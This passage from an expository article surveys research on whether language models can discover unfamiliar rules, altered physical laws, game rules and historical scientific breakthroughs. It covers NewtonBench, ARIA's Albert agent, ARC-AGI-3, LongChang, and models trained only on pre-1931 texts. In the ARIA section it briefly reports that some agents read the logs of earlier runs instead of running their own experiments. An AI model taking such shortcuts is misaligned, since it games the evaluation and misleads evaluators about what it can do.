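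The reasoning models did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the group examined the two Gemini models more closely, both applied the rules almost perfectly if the prompt listed the coordinates, so they too had trouble with the positions, not the rules. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The scoring did not check whether they had put the words in the right places. Telling the reasoning models the size of the grid, and that the examples paired one position with another, improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

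Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning generally made it perform worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did considerably better with no written reasoning, especially at predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without it, Flash had to rely on its internal map instead of a faulty written one.

When the prompt states the structure outright, reasoning helps much more clearly. In the test with reordered weekdays, David and Fomin asked for the day one to six steps ahead. When the prompt told the models to go through the order one step at a time instead of answering at once, accuracy rose from 57% to 100% for the largest Gemma model and from 44% to 99% for the largest Qwen model. The models could find the next day in a single pass, but for longer distances they had to write down the intermediate days, as transformers do with running parities.

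### Worked examples from other worlds

Later work suggests that the right prompt can close part of the gap. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) puts worked examples before the question. Each example contains a walk, the instructions and the correct answer, and uses a grid or other structure of the same shape with the words in different places. The examples improved the models' accuracy. They also made disturbing the internal map more damaging, which suggests that the models had begun to rely on the map. The same method improved results on Othello, web-agent tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with unstated rules.

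Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar on the 5-by-5 grid without success. Their prompts contained three walks, each followed by three examples of the rule, but every word kept its place throughout. Moving the words between cases may matter because only the shape then stays the same, so a model cannot reuse earlier word pairs. Nobody has yet isolated this difference. The gap between understanding a counter-intuitive rule and carrying it out also appears beyond small puzzles. *ICLWorld* (2026) reports a large gap in six frontier models that work as agents.

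## Invented physical laws and games with unknown rules

The orbit models and the language models that had to learn a grid from a prompt could use only the data researchers gave them. A language model acting as an agent can also run experiments, so it can look for cases where a familiar law and an unfamiliar one predict different results. Researchers test this ability in simulated worlds with altered physical laws and in games with unexplained rules.

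A low score on such a test does not by itself show why the model failed. The model may keep applying a familiar law from its training text, or it may choose uninformative experiments. The test may also be flawed, for instance if it erases the model's memory between moves.

### Telling an altered law from the familiar one

Suppose that gravity in an invented world falls with the distance r to the power 2.5:

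F = G′ · m₁ · m₂ / r^2.5

A single measurement cannot reveal this, because the constant G′ is also unknown. If two masses of 1 attract each other with a force of 25 at a distance of 2, the inverse-square law fits with a constant of 100 and the altered law with a constant of about 141. The agent has to keep the masses fixed and change the distance. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2² = 4 under the familiar law, but by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, under the altered one.

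| Distance | Inverse-square law | Altered law (r^2.5) | Inverse-square law with an extra exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The measurement at distance 2 rules out the familiar law but doesn't establish the altered one. The law in the last column multiplies the inverse-square law by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, and it matches the altered law at distances 1 and 2. The agent needs to measure the force at a third distance to tell them apart. It should also double each mass in turn, since the altered law might also change how force depends on each mass.

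Measurements at a well-chosen distance can quickly overcome even a strong prior. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or 20 bits, in favor of the inverse-square law. It knows the force at distance 1 exactly, and every further measurement has a random error of about 10%. Each measurement at distance 2 then shifts the odds towards the true law by about 8.7 bits on average, so three are typically enough to overcome the initial odds. At distance 1.01, the two laws' predictions differ by only 0.5%, and the agent would need about 11,000 measurements.

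### NewtonBench

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks of this kind, based on 12 physical laws. Team members with a Physics Olympiad background altered each law by changing its exponents or operations, without adding variables. Gravity has nine altered versions. In one of the easiest, the force falls with distance as 1/r^1.5. In another, it falls as 1/r^2.6 and depends on only one of the masses. In a third, it grows with the square of the distance.

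The agent can run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 measurements in each. In the simplest setting, it chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. In the other settings, the law is part of a larger system and the agent sees only the final output. For example, in a task about the speed of sound, the agent chooses the properties of a gas and the distance to a wall, and receives only the time an echo takes to return. The agent is told how the rest of the system works, in this case that the sound travels to the wall and back, so it can calculate the speed from the time.

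An answer counts as correct if its formula is equivalent to the true law, apart from the values of its constants. A language model checks this equivalence, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. A separate score measures how well the formula predicts new data.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025. GPT-5 did best, with 72.9% of its laws correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.0%. The three models that did not reason at length before answering all scored below 10%. The next table covers runs in which GPT-5 could also write and execute code, and shows how its accuracy fell as the equation and the system around it became more complex.

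| Altered equation | Law measured directly | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| Medium | 94% | 77% | 43% |
| Hard | 73% | 54% | 31% |

The group added random errors to the measurements given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. Even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 13–15%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1. The predictive score changed much less, which suggests that many of the wrong formulas predicted nearly as well as the right ones. A model that stops once its formula fits can easily submit a wrong one.

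Familiarity with the real laws does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Most of the reasoning models were right 80–100% of the time in the easiest setting, even though the textbook law was wrong there too. Average accuracy was 48.6% for gravity, one of the best-known laws in physics, and only 18.1% for the Bose–Einstein distribution, an advanced topic in statistical physics. If familiarity were the main problem, gravity should have been among the hardest. This comparison is only suggestive, because some of the altered equations are also harder than others. Running the same tasks with the ordinary laws would be a more direct test. *PhysGym* offers another approach by letting researchers vary how much prior knowledge the agent receives about a physical system.

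NewtonBench also makes discovery easier than it would be in a truly unfamiliar world because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out, the agent already knows which variables matter. It only has to find the formula, whereas Newton also had to find the right concepts. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks on similar grounds, and instead has agents place test particles in worlds with unusual force laws and watch how the particles move.

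Researchers are still using NewtonBench with newer models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) runs all of NewtonBench's tasks, without noise, on recent Gemini models. Much stronger models have since replaced those that produced the 2025 scores.

### When code tools help

Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a code interpreter. It clearly helped the models that scored below 40%, but the stronger ones did slightly worse with it. GPT-5 fell from 72.9% to 69.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65.0% to 62.0%.

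The group explains this by how the two kinds of model used code. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, used 45% of its code for arithmetic, which it often got wrong without code. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code to fit functions to the data. Fitting can quickly produce a formula that is good enough, and the model may then stop looking for a different kind of law. Once Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code even once, it used phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" less often relative to words such as "confirm" and "refine". Zheng and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

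If this explanation is right, the stronger models lost points because they explored poorly. Agents can also fail after exploring well enough. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests agents on published scientific laws and invented variants of them, and reports that agents often did not submit the best of the candidate laws they had found.

### ARIA's hidden rules

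The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, tried a more open-ended test. Some people had argued to the agency that language models can find only simple variations of rules they have already seen, however many instruments they have. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe a program called Albert, which they built to test this. Albert runs a language model in several roles:

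1. An explorer uses the instruments to make some initial observations.
2. A theorist reads the record and proposes several hypotheses, with an experiment for each.
3. A director chooses a hypothesis to test, or submits a final theory.
4. A technician carries out the chosen experiment.

The last three steps repeat for up to 24 hours. When the record becomes too long for the model, another role summarises it.

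Albert worked in five simulated worlds, which covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had three to six fictitious instruments and about five hidden rules that made experiments turn out very differently than they would on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha have not published the rules, because future models might then learn them in training.

They tested models from OpenAI and Google, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. GPT-5.5 discovered all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and there were some that no model found. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 or so rules.

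The scoring is generous in some ways. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted, so a model that found every rule in one attempt and failed the other two would get full marks. The scoring did not penalize false rules, although it gave no credit for partly correct ones. Even so, a model that could not reason beyond ordinary chemistry would not have found all five rules. The claim about simple variations is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see how far the rules are from known science.

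The results also do not show why the models missed the other rules. Albert's separate roles often make it possible to tell whether a run failed because of a bad hypothesis, a badly chosen experiment, careless execution or a poor summary, but Rowstron and Chadha report only the number of rules found. In their early tests, agents could see the logs of earlier runs, and some read the logs instead of doing their own experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from one another.

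In a separate task, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. Access to code again helped little in general. Gemini 3.1 wrote large optimisation programs and found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run. GPT-5.4 wrote small scripts to test variations of its best result so far and used about 35. Many of the larger programs ran out of time or memory. How much code helped in this task depended mostly on whether the model used it in a way that suited its budget.

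### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out both the rules and the goal of a game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, released it in March 2026 as the successor to its visual puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark has 135 games, 110 of them private. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it has to discover what each action does.

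The designers do not assume that players start with no knowledge. Their games rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge:

- Objects persist over time, and they can move, collide or hide one another.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected or inside one another.
- Things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- Some objects act on purpose and pursue goals.

The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so their rules are new, but the rules concern familiar kinds of things. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

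Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this standard, so it does not imply that a typical person solves them all.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who see the game for the first time. Thinking does not count as an action. For each completed level,

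score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the agent)²

with a cap on the credit for doing better than people. The baseline is roughly the median player among those who completed the level. If that player needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more, because they require a better understanding of the rules.

In practice, the agent that needs 100 actions scores nothing, because the foundation saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. Finishing the level at that point would still earn 4%. A model that has learned a level's rules but works slowly can therefore get the same score as one that never learns them.

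### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures from launch, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten players.) The next models did not beat Opus 4.6's score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

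The designers had evidence that the models could at least read the grid. A team at Duke University had built a harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory and tools. Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it in a variant of one game, but 0% both ways in another game. The designers concluded that human-made strategies had helped in the first game but did not carry over to new ones.

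Later results suggest that memory was a large part of the problem. The official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and kept only its visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the game when the record grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

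The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI's title gives a threefold gain, so the two percentages may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software made specially for the benchmark.

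The foundation now reports both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a later OpenAI model at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Keeps only the notes the model writes | Also keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model solved nearly everything at any level of effort when it had access to its earlier reasoning, but its score varied widely when it did not. Much of its apparent inability to learn the rules was therefore an inability to remember what it had already worked out. Memory cannot explain all of the progress between models, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under similar restrictions.

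GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that keeps its reasoning. The winner of a separate competition for open-source, offline systems scored 72.56%.

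GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a shorthand that it invented for each game. When it could also write code, it built a small model of the game and checked the model's predictions against what happened. Other developers require such checks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent called Retrodict, which may act on a proposed rule only if the rule reproduces everything the agent has already seen in the game. The agent therefore cannot keep a familiar but wrong rule just because it has forgotten the evidence against it.

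ARC-AGI-3 can reveal little about how strongly familiar laws bias a model's answers, because its games are designed to avoid prior knowledge rather than contradict it. Their rules also never involve chance. A perfect score shows that a model can quickly learn new rules that combine familiar kinds of things, but not that it would notice if the laws of motion had changed.

### Noticing that a law has changed

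In NewtonBench and ARIA's experiments, the agent was told that there was a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed this hint. In their test, LongChang, they place a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and ask it only to explore freely and report what it learns. The model can push, throw and move the objects and build its own instruments. One of the 15 rooms follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. In one of them, heavier objects fall more slowly, and a ball four times as heavy as another accelerates half as fast.

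A report counts as a discovery only if it identifies the altered law, including the objects and conditions it applies to, and if experiments support every claim. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and 11 other models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

In its best runs, GPT-6 Astra used experiments to decide between explanations. In one room, a red and a blue ball changed colors when they collided. Either the balls swapped colors, or each collision turned red into blue and blue into red. Both explanations fitted the first observations, so GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. They stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

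Its failures were mostly incomplete discoveries. Nearly all its reports (97.6%) had adequate evidence, but only 19% stated the full law. In one room, for example, it found that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. It usually stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 did not help. Building instruments did help, since its discovery rate without them was only 4.8%.

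Other models missed the anomaly altogether. In another room, a red ball began to move north while GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue one. The model postponed its plans so it could investigate, and discovered a northward force that any push or throw temporarily switched off. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its original tests.

Results from the room with ordinary physics are evidence that a strong belief in ordinary physics is not the general reason models ignore such events, though it might explain some cases. There, the judge rejected 36% of all reports for claiming an altered law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. One model concluded that a gray tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push. The more common problem is that models lack the controlled comparison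 that would show whether a law has changed.

The test's instructions account for some of the low scores. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, still far below its nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The gap is probably because a game shows when a level is complete, so a model with an incomplete rule gets evidence that something is missing. In LongChang the model has to decide when to stop investigating, and it often stops while its explanation fits everything it has tried so far.

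## Language models trained only on old texts

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers would train a system on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him defining AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, he also said that current systems do not generate new scientific hypotheses of this calibre.

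Several groups have trained language models only on old texts. None has come close to Einstein's theory. But the models are small, and later knowledge leaks into some of them, so their failures are weak evidence about what a stronger model could do.

### Why general relativity needs new concepts

Many discoveries add facts without changing the terms scientists use to describe the world. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune after calculating that an unseen planet must be pulling on Uranus. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose elliptical orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. They named the supposed planet Vulcan but never found it.

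General relativity explains Mercury's orbit without another planet, but it needs a different ontology, in which curved spacetime replaces the force of gravity.

In 1911 Einstein calculated that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. He had already concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, but he still treated space as flat. In his final theory, the curvature of space doubles the figure to about 1.7. A model that combined Einstein's new principle with flat space would therefore predict only half the correct bending.

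A model could also produce a respectable theory without changing its concept of space. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and could be stated in flat spacetime. It predicted that gravity would not bend starlight, but nobody had tested this yet, and Mercury's orbit was the main evidence against the theory. Examiners would have to decide in advance whether to accept such an answer.

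The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it may seem. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907, so a model trained on a good collection of texts would only have to get from there to curved spacetime. The collection would need to include texts in German and French, because Einstein wrote in German, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita's 1900 paper on the mathematics he later used was in French.

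Because Hassabis named the discovery, developers could also prepare a system for it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. The system could train on a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and consult it again during the test.

### Machina Mirabilis

For a harder version of the test, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The text therefore predated special relativity and quantum theory as well. Hla then gave the model prompts describing observations about light, radiation and free fall that physicists of the time could not explain.

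The photoelectric effect is an example. Light can knock electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more of them, but not faster ones, whereas light of a higher frequency does produce faster ones. This is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave, because a stronger wave should give each electron more energy. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in packets. The highest energy an electron can have on leaving the metal is then

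E = hf − W

where f is the frequency of the light, h is a constant and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal.

Machina Mirabilis once generated an answer in which light breaks up into many separate pulses, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*. These pulses resemble Einstein's packets, but the answer lacks the link between energy and frequency that explains the observations. The model may have picked up the image from old texts that discuss Newton's view that light consists of particles.

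Most of the model's answers failed. They sounded like physics but usually imitated the old texts without relating the observations to one another. Hla also supplied the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift, which had led Einstein towards general relativity, but the model still did not arrive at the theory. Hla drew only cautious conclusions from the occasional answers that came close.

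Hla also noticed that more training on physics seemed to strengthen the model's preference for classical terms. This is unsurprising, because training rewards the model for predicting what authors before 1900 wrote, and those authors explained light as waves in an invisible medium called the ether. A perfect predictor of their texts would do the same, even if it could also represent a better theory. Nearly all physicists in 1900 would have failed the same test. The model's answers are therefore evidence of what is probable in its training text, and much weaker evidence of what it can represent.

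### How later knowledge gets in

A model trained only on old books can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers or from scores given to its own answers. Modern language models are the cheapest source of both, but their training data includes general relativity, so their examples and scores may pass on ideas that are missing from the old books.

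Scores alone can carry a lot of information. A judge that picks the better of two answers passes on at most one bit per choice. Einstein's field equation is about 20 characters long, or 160 bits at eight bits per character, so a few hundred suitable choices could in principle steer a model to it. A judge that rates only clarity and politeness would pass on much less physics, but it could still favor answers that sound modern.

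A modern model that grades the final test may read the correct theory into a vague answer, because it has been trained on that theory. For example, it could take the phrase "separate pulses" as evidence of quantum theory. Examiners could guard against this by asking for a number, such as how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun, since a tested model without the correct theory is unlikely to answer 1.7 arcseconds by accident.

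The old texts are another source of leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that some leaks came from long-running serials. If a journal was founded before 1913, volumes published decades later could also pass the date filter. The paper adds that leaked attitudes, such as later social values, are harder to detect than leaked events.

Even a small leak of later text could undermine Hassabis's test. A single physics textbook from 1920 could contain Einstein's whole theory, and at 100,000 tokens it would make up less than 0.0005% of Machina Mirabilis's training text. If a model did produce Einstein's equations, critics would first want to know whether its training text contained them.

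### A model from 1930

The largest of these models with published details is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin" trained on recent web pages with the same architecture and amount of computation, so any difference between the two models must come from the text.

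The modern twin did better on standard tests. When the group removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects account for much of the remaining gap.

The group also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones. Surprise rose most steeply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

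The researchers' most informative experiment tested whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program one. They showed talkie a few short Python programs and asked it to write another. It had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Its modern twin, which had seen code on the web, did far better, but the models trained on old texts improved slowly as their size increased.

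All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "talkie" becomes "yfqpnj". Talkie had to write the decoding function, and did so by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that talkie understood inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that makes the right change only 3% of the time has a 95% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. Still, talkie learned enough of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples to write programs that run.

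The model talkie has some knowledge of events after 1930. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of the laws he signed. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The developers avoided modern chat transcripts in post-training but used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

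### Too small for the test?

An obvious objection to these results is that the models are tiny by current standards. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar project for Polish, gives the sizes of two more models, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. The last column of the table compares training computation with that of GPT-3, assuming that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020.

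| Model | Texts from before | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 0.1% |
| Ranke-4B | various years, 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 0.7% |
| talkie | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 6% |

GPT-3 itself could not do physics research, so nobody should expect these models to do it. They even know less about their own period than modern models do. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie's original version did best on a different measure, the probability that a model assigns to authentic answers, which depends a good deal on period style.

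Levine and colleagues announced a GPT-3-level successor for the summer of 2026, but *Chronologic*, which appeared that September, still used the 13-billion-parameter version. They estimate that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

Developers may be unable to build a model as capable as today's best from old texts alone, because there may be too little text. The Qwen2.5 models that learned impossible English had trained on 18 trillion tokens, and there is less text from before 1911 than from before 1931. Developers could add material without historical content, such as the output of random computations, or spend more on training the model to reason. Until someone builds such a model, a failure could be due to a bias towards classical physics or simply to limited capability.

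### Could a language model make Einstein's leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that size is not the main problem. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses general relativity as a case study and reaches the conclusion in five steps:

1. Discovery is a cycle, as Einstein described it in a letter. A scientist leaps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them and compares these with experience.
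2. Induction, or finding patterns in data, could not have supplied the axioms of general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted almost all the data.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them either, because it has to start from axioms.
4. Einstein must have used abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He did it by imagining what a falling person would feel.
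5. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they know the physical world only through text. They cannot simulate physical experience, so they cannot make the leap.

The second step is strong as far as measurements go. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A network trained to predict the planets' positions would have had almost no error left to reduce.

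But physicists also had a contradiction to resolve. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find such conflicts by searching the literature, but argues that finding an error is not the same as repairing it. Data also helped Einstein choose between repairs. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein came to doubt his 1913 theory partly because it failed to explain Mercury's orbit.

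A preference for simple theories might also have led to general relativity, which treats inertia and gravity as one thing. Zahavy answers that the theory became more complicated before it became simpler, so a system that looks for short descriptions would sooner have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. This is a good objection to searching by small improvements, but it does not apply to an ideal learner such as Solomonoff's, which compares complete theories instead of revising one step by step. However, no program can carry out that comparison exactly.

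The fifth step is the weakest. In a box that accelerates through empty space, the floor catches up with any loose object at the same rate, whatever the object's mass. In a box at rest on the Earth, a body with inertial mass mᵢ (its resistance to acceleration) and gravitational mass m_g (the strength of gravity's pull on it) falls with acceleration

a = (m_g / mᵢ) · g

If the ratio m_g / mᵢ is the same for all bodies, they also fall together, and nobody inside can tell the two boxes apart by dropping things. This argument takes only a few lines of text and algebra, all available before 1907. Einstein was original in refusing to treat the equal ratios as a coincidence and in extending the idea to light and clocks. Imagining the fall may have helped him, but Zahavy does not show that taking the same step requires bodily experience.

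Zahavy's claim is also narrower than the paper's title. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can perform the kind of abduction doctors use when they choose the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms. The paper describes the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction too, and models have since scored 100% on the latest version. But Zahavy denies that language models can invent a cause for which no words exist yet. As a remedy, the paper suggests training with interactive simulations such as DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent could, for example, cut the cable of Einstein's lift and see what happens.

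Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do the rest of the work, deriving general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even avoid Einstein's worst mistake. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had equations close to the final ones, but they wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and lost two years. A program could have dropped their assumptions one at a time until it found the faulty one.

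Developers could test this part of the argument separately by giving a model the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and asking it to derive the rest of the theory. Hla came close to this test by giving Machina Mirabilis the lift thought experiment. The model still failed, so coming up with the equivalence was not the only obstacle for a model of that size.

### New language and the choice of questions

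The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) that no computer will be fully fluent in a human language unless it is embedded in the society that speaks that language. If so, scientific revolutions should be especially hard for a model, because they change what words mean. After 1915, for example, physicists used "straight" for the path of a falling stone through spacetime. A model trained on text up to a cutoff date learns how people used such words before then and takes no part in the conversations that give them new uses.

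Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a related point about concepts using the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who in the 19th century replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations. These equations implied that electromagnetic waves must exist. A system trained on measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without ever leading anyone to radio.

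Models can at least use words in new ways. They pick up new relations between familiar words from a prompt, and GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game it played. Collins's argument is stronger if it is about acceptance, since a new concept becomes part of physics only when physicists start to use it. But a model could propose a concept and leave its acceptance to physicists, as Einstein did.

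Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new solution or capability | Transistors | Protein and weather prediction |
| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| C: a new principle or mathematical framework | General relativity | None |

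In their view, AI has developed in the opposite order to physics. People first predicted eclipses, then found laws, and then found principles. Early AI programs searched for explicit laws, whereas the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold, predict very well without producing any.

Shalyt and colleagues disagree with Zahavy that AI lacks the ability to come up with new ideas. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. Einstein, for example, spent most of a decade on general relativity. Good physicists have a feeling for which ideas merit such effort but rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also favors answers that fit a field's consensus, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

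Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that where its answers differed from the experts', some of the errors were the experts'. But the physicist Suvrat Raju said that current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying.

The empty cell in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because people make discoveries of the third kind only a few times in a generation and language models have only recently become able to do research-level physics. Physicists may also need decades to recognise such a discovery.

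In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity in empty space, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes mixed reactions, including from one physicist who pointed to problems the AI had introduced and another critic who called the work a publicity stunt. Even if the theory holds up, it will be hard to tell how much of its central idea came from the model.

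Shalyt and colleagues want to give models tools for proposing temporary axioms, calculating their consequences and revising them when a contradiction appears. They also support tests with historical cutoffs and with invented laws, because the results could help explain why some theories remain undiscovered. If models could rediscover old theories but found no new ones, the remaining theories might be too complex or impossible to test.

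### New concepts in AI mathematics

Mathematics gives the best evidence so far that AI can produce new concepts. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. Pushing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives a fifth, because the short diagonal then also has length 1.

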